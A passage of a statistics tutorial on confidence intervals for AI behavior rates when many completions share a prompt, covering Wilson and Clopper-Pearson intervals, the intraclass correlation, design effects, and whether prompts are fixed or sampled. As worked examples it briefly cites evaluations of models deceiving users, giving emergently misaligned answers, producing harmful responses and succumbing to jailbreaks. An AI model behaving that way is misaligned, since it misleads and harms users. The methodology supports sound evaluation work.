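# Confidence intervals for AI behavior rates when completions share prompts: clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

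## What does an interval around an AI behavior rate claim?

A behavior rate is the probability that an AI system's output shows some defined behavior, such as refusing a request or deceiving a user, averaged over a stated set or population of prompts. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a helpful answer on the next. Evaluators therefore send each prompt many times and count how often the behavior occurs. Each output is called a completion, and a grader (a person or another program) marks it 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Grading errors need separate correction because the standard interval formulas assume the grades are correct.

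An evaluator who samples $m$ completions for each of $G$ prompts has $N = Gm$ completions. If $X$ of them show the behavior, the estimated rate is $\hat p = X/N$. A confidence interval is a range around that estimate, and its width reflects how far the estimate may be from the true rate by chance. Completions of the same prompt resemble each other, but the textbook formulas treat all $N$ completions as independent.

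In an invented example, an evaluator writes 20 prompts that might elicit some misbehavior from a model and samples 50 completions of each, 1,000 in all. The misbehavior never appears on 12 of the prompts. On the other eight, it appears in 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 20, 30 and 40 of the 50 completions. The total is 120 occurrences, so the estimated rate is 12%.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

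Suppose the evaluator ran the whole study again. The count would probably not be 120 a second time; it might be 111, or 134. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the rate over such repetitions. If the 1,000 completions were independent trials with one common probability, it would be

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000}} \approx 0.0103,$$

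or about one percentage point.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that is meant to capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of a study. The method's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it actually does. Coverage describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true rate or misses it. Evaluators cannot observe coverage in a real study because they do not know the true rate. Statisticians derive it from probability theory, or they simulate thousands of data sets from a rate they have chosen and count how often the interval contains it. If a nominal 95% method has 85% coverage, its intervals miss the true rate 15% of the time, three times as often as they should.

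Readers often confuse the standard error with the confidence interval. Many charts from AI developers have error bars that extend one standard error either side of the estimate. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, as Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, yet people tend to read it as close to certain. For the invented data, the bar would run from 11% to 13%, half the width of a 95% interval.

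### Three formulas for one proportion

Most intervals for a proportion come from inverting a statistical test. For each possible rate $p$, we test whether the observed count is compatible with it. The interval is the set of rates that the test fails to reject.

The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is the one in most introductory textbooks:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\%}.$$

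The Wald interval contains every candidate rate $p$ that a Wald test would not reject. The test statistic is the distance from $\hat p$ to $p$ divided by a standard error estimated from $\hat p$.

Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 changes one thing in that test. It takes the standard error that would hold if the candidate were true, so that a candidate survives when $|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Now $p$ stands on both sides. Squaring gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

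$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}.$$

The midpoint is slightly closer to one half than $\hat p$ is, as if the evaluator had seen about two extra completions with the behavior and two extra without it.

Clopper and Pearson (1934) dropped the normal approximation altogether and inverted the binomial test, which uses the exact probabilities of each count. Their lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which a count of $X$ or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and their upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which a count of $X$ or fewer would:

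$$P(\text{count} \ge X \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(\text{count} \le X \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

When $X = 0$ the lower end is 0, and when $X = N$ the upper end is 1. The Python library SciPy provides both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson interval in one function.

The choice of interval matters most for rates near 0 or 1, and many of the behaviors that worry evaluators are rare. If the behavior never appears, $\hat p = 0$, the estimated standard error is also 0, and the normal interval shrinks to a single point, even though 50 completions without the behavior can't prove that the model never produces it. With a few occurrences, the normal interval extends below 0. *CompoSET* (2026), a test of how vision-language models handle small edits to a scene, reports an audit with a rate of 0.67%, or two occurrences in 300 items. The paper uses the normal interval for mid-range scores and the Wilson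 interval for this rate. The table gives the three intervals for that count, for a single prompt with no occurrences in 50 completions, and for the invented data as a whole.

| Interval (95%) | 0 of 50 | 2 of 300 | 120 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0% | −0.25 to 1.59% | 9.99 to 14.01% |
| Wilson | 0 to 7.13% | 0.18 to 2.40% | 10.13 to 14.16% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 7.11% | 0.08 to 2.39% | 10.05 to 14.18% |

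Cutting the normal interval off at zero would not fix it. For two occurrences in 300, the interval would still include a rate of exactly zero, which the two occurrences rule out, and its upper limit would still be 1.59%, compared with 2.4% for the other methods.

Even with a large sample, the normal interval can contain the true rate much less often than its nominal 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage climbs slowly with the number of trials to 94.5% at 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because counts are whole numbers. With one occurrence in 591 trials, the interval's upper end lies just above 0.5%. With one more trial, it falls just below, and the interval no longer contains the true rate. A study has about a 15% chance of getting exactly one occurrence, so coverage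 falls by about 15 percentage points.

The Wilson interval's coverage also dips, but less deeply over most of the range. Where the expected number of occurrences is at least one, its worst coverage in large samples is 92%, against 86% for the normal interval. At lower expected counts, Wilson coverage falls to 83.8% in a narrow range around 0.18. Clopper-Pearson coverage never drops below 95%, but the intervals are often wider than they need to be. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson, among others. An evaluator who has to guarantee that an upper limit on a dangerous behavior holds may still accept the extra width. Some current papers use both methods. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, uses Wilson intervals for single proportions and Clopper-Pearson bounds for zero counts.

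At 120 of 1,000 the argument hardly matters, because the three methods agree to within a fifth of a percentage point.

### Where the call for error bars came from

For years most published evaluations of language models had no intervals of any kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that the usual practice was to print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be luck. His paper, which appeared in November 2024 and which later papers and software cite, made five recommendations:

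- Report a standard error with each score, using the central limit theorem (the result that averages of many independent draws follow a roughly normal distribution).
- Where questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, compute clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation inside a group.
- Reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question or, where the model answers without reasoning first, by using its next-token probabilities directly.
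- Compare two models through their differences on each question, not through their two overall scores.
- Calculate in advance whether the evaluation has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

When an evaluation samples several answers to each question, pooling all the answers to compute one standard error violates the assumption of independent draws, as Miller notes in passing. The safe approach is to average the answers to each question first, then compute the standard error across questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, says the open-source evaluation framework Inspect does this when a user asks for repeated runs. The post also reports that clustered standard errors on popular evaluations can be over three times as large as naive ones.

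*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), explained the basic statistics using a recent paper as its case study. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2025), agreed that evaluations need error bars but objected to the normal approximation for benchmarks of fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% normal intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time. The paper recommended Wilson or Bayesian intervals for such data and came with a small library, bayes_evals. It also tested clustered questions, for which Wilson intervals were not adequate.

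In 2026 the US standards agency NIST also published a formal statistical framework, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). An ICLR review of the same year, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, concluded that the tools already exist and that adoption is uneven. That seems fair, though "uneven" may understate the problem, since Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Lack of software is no longer much of an excuse, because Arawjo maintains a Python package, evalstats, and another, *evalci* (2026), has a function for repeated answers to the same question that resamples whole groups of answers together.

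Some recent papers report Wilson intervals with a warning about them. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which has language models play strategic games, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are near 0 or 1, but warns that repeated trials share a prompt and that intervals that ignore this are too narrow. For comparisons based on 50 prompts and 750 runs per condition, *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) uses Wilson intervals only descriptively and identifies the prompt, not the single observation, as the right unit for inference.

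### Would 20 fresh prompts land in the range?

The normal, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas all assume that the $N$ completions are independent trials with the same probability of showing the behavior. A naive interval applies one of these formulas to all $N$ completions, ignoring which completions share a prompt. For the invented data, the naive Wilson interval runs from 10.1% to 14.2%.

The assumption is usually sound within one prompt. If the evaluator samples 50 completions of the same prompt under the same settings, each in a fresh conversation, they are 50 draws from one distribution. The assumption would also suit a study that drew 1,000 prompts separately from a large population and sampled one completion of each. Before its prompt was drawn, each completion's chance of showing the behavior would equal the population's rate.

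The invented study fits neither case. If all its completions had a 12% chance of showing the behavior, a prompt would produce about six occurrences in 50 completions, give or take two or three. The chance of a prompt producing none would be $0.88^{50}$, roughly 1 in 600, but 12 of the 20 prompts produced none. At the other end, the prompt with 40 occurrences has a Wilson interval from 67% to 89%, while a prompt with none has one from 0 to 7%, so no single probability fits both. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports a related departure in real evaluations, whose results often vary more across repeats than binomial sampling predicts, especially when the model acts as an agent.

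How useful the naive interval is depends on whether a repeat of the evaluation would use the same prompts. A second run of the same 20 prompts would probably give a rate between 10.1% and 14.2%. But most people want to know how the model behaves on prompts of that kind, and another evaluator testing the same behavior would write 20 different ones.

Two prompts account for 70 of the 120 occurrences. If the evaluator had written another harmless prompt instead of the one with 40 occurrences, the estimate would have been 80 in 1,000, or 8%. If a second prompt with 40 occurrences had replaced a harmless one, the estimate would have been 16%. Changing one prompt in 20 can therefore move the estimate well outside the naive interval, and sampling more completions of the same prompts would only make that interval narrower. The formula leaves out the resemblance between completions of the same prompt,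 which statisticians measure with the intraclass correlation.

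## Why is the interval too narrow when completions share prompts, and by how much?

An estimated behavior rate varies by chance with which prompts are chosen and which completions are sampled. We can calculate the naive formula's error by splitting the variance into these two parts.

### The two parts of the variance

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a completion of prompt $i$ shows the behavior. Assume that the $G$ prompts are independent draws from a large population of prompts, in which the $p_i$ have mean $p$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$ (b for "between prompts"). Miller makes the same assumption about benchmark questions, which he imagines coming from an unseen "super-population". An evaluator who cares only about the existing prompts would treat them as fixed and leave $\sigma_b^2$ out of the calculation.

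Each completion of prompt $i$ is like a toss of a biased coin, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Let $\sigma_w^2$ (w for "within prompts") be the average of this variance over the population of prompts.

The law of total variance says that the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance. Apply it to the share of one prompt's $m$ completions that show the behavior. Given the prompt, that share has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/m$. Over the population of prompts its variance is therefore $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m$. The estimated rate $\hat p$ is the average of $G$ such shares, one per prompt and all independent of each other, so

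$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gm}.$$

For comparison, consider a single completion of a single random prompt. It is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the law splits this into $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2$. The variance behind the naive interval is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{Gm} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gm}.$$

The two expressions have the same within-prompt term. The naive formula's between-prompt term is too small by a factor of $m$, because the formula divides the variance between prompts by the number of completions, as if each completion had its own prompt.

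In the invented data, the 20 observed rates are twelve zeros and 2, 4, 8, 16, 30, 40, 60 and 80%. Their variance around the mean of 12% is 0.0524 (dividing the squared deviations by 19). A little of that is noise, since 50 completions do not pin down a prompt's rate exactly. The average of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, multiplied by 50/49 to remove a small bias, estimates $\sigma_w^2$ as 0.0569. The noise in each observed rate is a fiftieth of this, or 0.0011, which leaves 0.0513 for $\sigma_b^2$. The variance of the estimated rate is then

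$$\frac{0.0513}{20} + \frac{0.0569}{1000} = 0.00256 + 0.00006 = 0.00262,$$

and its square root, the standard error, is 5.1 percentage points. The naive standard error was 1.0. Nearly 98% of the variance comes from the choice of prompts.

A normal interval with the larger standard error runs from about 2% to 22%, while the naive interval runs from 10% to 14%. Even the wider interval is rough, because there are only 20 prompts and they are very uneven. The naive interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors to either side of the estimate, which is only 0.39 times the larger standard error. If the estimates are roughly normal, an interval that short contains the true rate in about 31% of repetitions instead of 95%.

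### The intraclass correlation

Two completions of the same prompt share $p_i$ and are otherwise independent, so their covariance is $E[p_i^2] - p^2$, which is $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing by the variance of a single completion gives their correlation, the intraclass correlation or ICC:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

The ICC is therefore also the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same rate and 1 if each prompt produces the behavior either always or never. For the invented data it is 0.0513/0.1082, or 0.47.

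Prompts can produce sharply different results for reasons that have little to do with the behavior under test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites work in which extra spaces, altered punctuation or reordered examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An evaluator's prompts for the same misbehavior usually differ in much more than punctuation.

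The ICC can be high even when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of completions. If the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, the ICC is only 0.003, and 50 completions per prompt are nearly as informative as independent ones. If instead one prompt in 50 elicits the misbehavior half the time and the others never do, the overall rate is still 1% but the ICC is 0.49. Jailbreaks are probably closer to the second case, because they work on some phrasings and fail on the rest.

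### The design effect and the effective sample size

Dividing the true variance by the naive one gives the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p(1-p)/N} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewers save travel by questioning several households on one street, and neighbors tend to give similar answers. Papers on language models usually credit it to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to a panel of nine AI graders who tend to make the same mistakes, with graders in place of households. If prompts have unequal numbers of completions $m_i$ and the evaluator pools them all, $\sum m_i^2/N$ replaces $m$. This value is always larger than the average number of completions per prompt, so a few heavily sampled prompts raise the design effect.

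The effective sample size is $N$ divided by the design effect, the number of independent completions that would give the same precision:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Gm}{1+(m-1)\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{G}{\rho} \quad \text{as } m \to \infty.$$

So a prompt can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent completions, however many the evaluator samples from it.

For the invented data, the formula gives a design effect of $1 + 49 \times 0.474 = 24.2$. Dividing the squares of the two standard errors gives 24.8. The results differ slightly because the estimate of the between-prompt variance divides by 19, while the naive formula in effect divides by 20. The design effect is therefore about 25, and the 1,000 completions are worth about 40 independent ones. This is close to the maximum of 42 for this set of prompts, since each prompt can be worth at most 2.1 independent completions, however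 many are sampled.

The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 25 makes the interval five times as wide. The table applies the estimated variances to other ways of allocating a sampling budget.

| Prompts | Completions per prompt | Total completions | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 35 | 5.6 |
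| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 41 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 42 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 345 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Increasing the completions per prompt from 5 to 500 on the same 20 prompts requires 100 times as many completions but lowers the standard error by half a point. Spreading 1,000 completions over 200 prompts instead of 20 lowers it by almost two thirds. The naive standard error of 1.0 is correct only for the bottom row.

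Miller works through a similar case for a benchmark in which the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance 1/6, which makes the ICC one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the mean score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He advises stopping once $\sigma_w^2/m$ is small compared with $\sigma_b^2$. In the invented data, $\sigma_w^2/m$ is already a ninth of $\sigma_b^2$ at ten completions per prompt.

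That advice leaves out cost. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as a completion, a standard result from survey sampling is that $m = \sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$ completions per prompt give the most precision for a fixed budget. If the ICC is 0.47 and writing and checking a prompt costs as much as sampling and grading 100 completions, the best choice is 10 or 11 completions per prompt.

Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero a model gives (nearly) the same completion every time, so the within-prompt variance disappears, but the variance between prompts can increase. In his uniform example, with true/false questions, each question's chance of success is rounded to 0 or 1 at temperature zero, and the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The ICC is then 1, so extra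 completions add no information. Lowering the temperature can also change the rate itself, so the evaluator estimates the rate at a setting that users may never see.

### Sizes measured in real evaluations

*Who Gets Named*, the study of when language models name individuals, reports all three quantities. Its author, who works at the company Rankfor.AI, put 120 prompts such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?" to four models, five times each, which gave 20 answers per prompt and 2,400 in all. The models named an individual professional in 25.8% of the answers. The study estimates an ICC of 0.258 and a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers provide about as much information as 407 independent answers.

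The correction widens the interval for the overall rate. The paper reports a Wilson interval of 24.1 to 27.6%, based on the full count of answers. With 407 effective answers, the interval would run from about 21.5 to 30%. The correction also leaves one of the paper's comparisons no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. On nine questions that exist in both English and a local language, models named someone in 37% of answers to the English version and 16% of answers to the translation, with 180 answers to each. A test that treats the 360 answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007. Correcting for a design effect of 6.5 raises it to 0.074.

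An ICC of 0.258 probably understates how similar any one model's answers to the same prompt are. The 20 answers to each prompt come from four models, whose naming rates range from 9% to 38%, and these differences count as variation within the prompt. The ICC also varies by market. With 20 answers per prompt, design effects range from 2.3 for the Polish prompts to 8.9 for the Baltic ones. Solving the formula for $\rho$ gives ICCs of about 0.07 and 0.41. Since the ICC can differ this much within one study, an evaluator has little reason to borrow one from somebody else's prompts.

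The ICC also depends on what the evaluator measures, even on the same completions. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and sampling each model 100 times per wording. The wording explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4% of the variance in their number. The total variance here includes differences between models, which don't matter when testing a single model. Excluding those differences, and counting each model's particular reaction to a wording as part of the prompt's effect, gives ICCs of roughly 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. At an ICC of 0.82, a hundred samples of one prompt give about as much information as 1.2 independent samples. These ICCs are for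 creativity scores, not behavior rates, but all ten prompts asked for the same thing, and a set of prompts for eliciting misbehavior would normally be more varied.

ICCs can be even higher when a model judges answers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each of 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct, the ICCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments of one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all settings, treating the ten judgments as independent would typically make the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

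Zhang and Martinez compute these correlations among items with the same true label, so the correlations do not come merely from some answers being right and others wrong. A model that gets an item wrong tends to get it wrong again on the next try. Having an AI grader grade a completion ten times and taking the majority therefore removes much less error than using ten independent graders would.

### When whole questions come in groups

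The design effect also applies when a cluster consists of different but related questions, as in Miller's 2024 measurements on Anthropic models. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, many questions refer to the same passage. RACE-H has a few exam questions per passage, and MGSM contains each mathematics problem in ten languages. The design effects in the table are the squares of Miller's ratios.

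| Benchmark | Average questions per group | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

If the groups within each benchmark were equal in size, these ratios would imply ICCs of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. DROP has the largest groups and the strongest correlation within them.

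Prompts for safety tests often come in groups too. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that many benchmarks are built from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per template and an ICC of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts, even with one completion per prompt. For such a benchmark, each cluster should contain all the prompts from one template.

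Ignoring shared prompts narrows the interval less when each prompt has only a few completions. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models propose research ideas for each of 200 sets of papers, then compared the proposals in pairs, six pairs to a set. Treating the 200 sets as the independent units, instead of the 1,200 pairs, widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27%, which corresponds to a design effect between 1.2 and 1.6. The ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples, because the gaps between them were much wider than either kind of interval. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) collects three answers in each conversation, so the design effect from clustering by conversation cannot exceed 3. Clustering this way increased the standard errors for most of its estimates of how far models mirror a user's politics.

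The problem disappears when each prompt has only one completion, because the design effect is 1 when $m$ is 1, whatever the value of $\rho$. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where users type their own prompts and pick the better of two models' answers, and compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow any correlation among votes on the same prompt. The median ratio was 1.000 and the 99th percentile was below 1.001, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice. The ratio would be near 1 even if the prompts differed greatly from one another.

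Lee also shows that even a very small correlation can matter when a cluster is large. A 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one model 55% of the time requires about 1,051 independent votes. If all the votes belonged to one cluster with an ICC of 0.0001, it would require 1,174. At an ICC of 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the cluster could never provide more information than 1,000 independent votes.

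### Refusal and misbehavior rates

Few ICCs have been published for refusal, deception or other misbehavior. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found none that reported how strongly completions of the same prompt depend on each other. Only one result in the nine documents gave both the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate. A reader can sometimes work out a rough ICC from other numbers in a paper.

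Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples such as insecure code, offers such a case. Much of this work relies on eight test questions that Betley and colleagues chose in 2025. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) samples 50 answers to each question from every version of the model, or 400 per version. Even at an ICC of 0.1, those 400 answers would be worth only about 68 independent ones. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of inference and warns that counting generations as independent "would inflate every sample size".

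For the main experiment, Nadaf adds 75 prompts with four answers each and runs the training three times, for a total of 2,100 answers to 83 prompts. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 21.3 to 34.6%. A naive interval that treated all 2,100 answers as independent would run from 25.8 to 29.6%. The published interval is about 3.5 times as wide, which implies a design effect near 12, so the 2,100 answers carry about as much information as 175 independent ones. Eight of the 83 prompts account for 1,200 of the answers, and with this uneven split an ICC of only 0.12 is enough to produce a design effect that large. The estimate is rough because some of the extra width may reflect differences between the three training runs.

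The choice of questions can also change the measured rate of misalignment. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues observed misaligned answers in 20% of samples on the eight selected questions but in 6% on a set of 48 preregistered questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), another study of misalignment, averages the repeated generations for each question before any statistical inference, so that questions with more samples do not get more weight.

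For refusals, the ICC can be estimated roughly from *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which collected 20 responses to each harmful prompt under varying random seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reports that a single response agreed with the majority verdict for its prompt 92.5% of the time. This puts the within-prompt variance between 0.038 and 0.069, but the ICC also depends on the overall refusal rate. If the model refused half of the time, the ICC would lie between 0.72 and 0.85. If it refused 90% of the time, the ICC would lie between 0.23 and 0.58. In either case most prompts get a consistent verdict, so repeated responses add little information about the overall rate. They are still useful for finding unstable prompts, which is why the paper recommends at least three samples per prompt.

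You can learn little about precision from a large total unless you also know the number of distinct prompts. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes about 4,100 simulated sessions behind its results on whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 misleads users. If the ICC were 0.2 and those sessions came from 41 scenarios with 100 sessions each, they would give about as much precision as 200 independent sessions. With the same ICC but 820 scenarios of five sessions each, they would give as much as nearly 2,300.

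An older disclosure, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, describes a test on 328 held-out prompts, as Kaur recounts it. For four of them, the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful, so the rate per response cannot be calculated.

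Users receive single responses, so the rate per response is more relevant for deployment, but the card doesn't include enough information to calculate it. If one harmful response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts contain between 4 and 20 harmful responses, and the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.22%. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. That is far above the rate for the whole set, and the ICC measures this kind of resemblance between completions.

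Under the same assumption, the rate per prompt also depends on how many responses the evaluators sampled. A prompt that elicits harm one time in 20 has a 5% chance of being flagged after one response, 23% after five and 92% after 50. With the same model, an evaluator who sampled 50 responses per prompt would probably have flagged more than four prompts.

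## Is the interval about these prompts or about prompts in general?

The standard error of 5.1 points for the invented data assumes that the 20 prompts are random draws from a large population. An evaluator might instead want to know only how often the model misbehaves on these 20 prompts. The best estimate is 12% for both questions, but the intervals are very different, and the naive interval is wrong for both.

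### The rate on exactly these prompts

An interval about only these prompts makes sense when the prompts matter in themselves. A company might run the same 20 known jailbreaks against every new version of its model, or an app might send a model only the 20 prompts assigned to its buttons. A repeat of the study would then use the same prompts, and only the completions would vary by chance.

Survey statisticians call this a stratified sample. Each prompt is a stratum, and the evaluator samples from every stratum. The observed rate $\hat p_i$ for prompt $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/m$, and the overall estimate averages $G$ such rates, so its estimated variance is

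$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{m-1}.$$

Dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ removes the small bias that comes from using $\hat p_i$ in place of the true $p_i$. In the invented data, $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ adds up to 1.116 over the 20 prompts. Dividing by 49 and then by 400 gives 0.000057, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. The normal interval runs from 10.5 to 13.5%.

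The naive standard error, 1.03 points, is larger than this. The naive interval would contain the true rate for these 20 prompts in about 99% of repetitions, but the true rate for a population of prompts in about 31%. This happens because the naive formula includes a between-prompt term that is too small when the prompts are sampled and should be absent when they are fixed.

The twelve prompts without any misbehavior add nothing to the sum, as if their rates were known to be exactly zero. This matters little here because none of their 600 completions showed the behavior, so their average rate is unlikely to exceed about 0.6%. Even that rate would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the overall figure.

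Extra completions per prompt help much more when the question is only about these 20 prompts. With 500 completions per prompt instead of 50, the standard error for these prompts would fall from 0.75 to 0.24 points, while the standard error for a population of prompts would stay at 5.1.

### The same counts can need different standard errors

Most evaluators want to draw conclusions about prompts they did not test. Miller assumes that the tested questions are drawn from a larger super-population, which lets researchers study the underlying skill instead of a score on particular questions. When questions come in groups, he instead assumes that the groups are drawn independently, but questions within a group need not be independent.

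Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to cluster should depend on how researchers sampled the units or assigned treatments to them, and that correlation within clusters is not a sufficient reason. In their simplest example, a researcher draws a random sample of individuals from a population. People in the same region resemble each other, so clustering by region makes the standard error larger. But the ordinary standard error is correct and the clustered one is too large, because the researcher sampled individuals rather than regions.

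Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 user prompts one by one from a chat log and samples one completion of each. About 50 of the prompts happen to fall on each of 20 topics, and the misbehavior counts by topic match the earlier invented counts, with none for 12 topics and 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 20, 30 and 40 for the others. Completions on the same topic are then as similar as completions of the same prompt were before. But a second draw of 1,000 prompts from that log would cover the same 20 topics in roughly the same proportions, so the correct standard error is the naive one, 1.03 points, rather than the 5.1 points that clustering by topic would give.

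The same table of counts can therefore have a standard error of 0.75, 1.03 or 5.1 points. The ICC is the same in all three cases, so a high ICC cannot show which standard error is right. Abadie and colleagues make the general point that a sample contains no information about whether its clusters were themselves sampled. For an evaluation, that information has to come from a description of how the evaluators got their prompts.

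Their main example shows how much unnecessary clustering can widen an interval. They estimate the association between college attendance and earnings among 2.6 million people in the US census, with 52 clusters (the 50 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico). The ordinary standard error is 0.0012, and clustering by state raises it to 0.0269. But the data include every state, so there are no unseen states to generalize to. A new formula that takes this into account gives 0.0035. In a simulation based on the same data, the clustered standard error was on average more than seven times the true one, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect in every sample. The ordinary intervals were too narrow and contained it in only 47% of samples.

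Those intervals were too narrow because of treatment assignment, the second reason for clustering. In the simulation, the chance of attending college differed from state to state. The equivalent in an evaluation would be testing a new safety instruction by running each scenario either entirely with it or entirely without it. The scenario is then the cluster, even if the evaluator drew every prompt separately.

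MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, call this view "design-based" and instead follow the traditional "model-based" approach, which treats a data set as one outcome of a random process and tries to learn about that process. Under this approach, an analyst who believes that each topic in the chat log has its own random effect would cluster by topic, even though the evaluator drew the prompts one by one. Clustering by topic makes sense if the claim is about next year's users, who may raise different topics, but it makes the interval five times too wide if the claim is about the log. The evaluator therefore has to decide what would change if somebody repeated the study before choosing a formula.

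### Prompts drawn from a defined list

Sometimes the population is a list. An evaluator may have 400 prompts but only enough money to test 20 of them. If the evaluator draws the $G$ prompts at random from a list of $P$, without repeats, and wants the average rate over the whole list, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \left(1-\frac{G}{P}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gm}.$$

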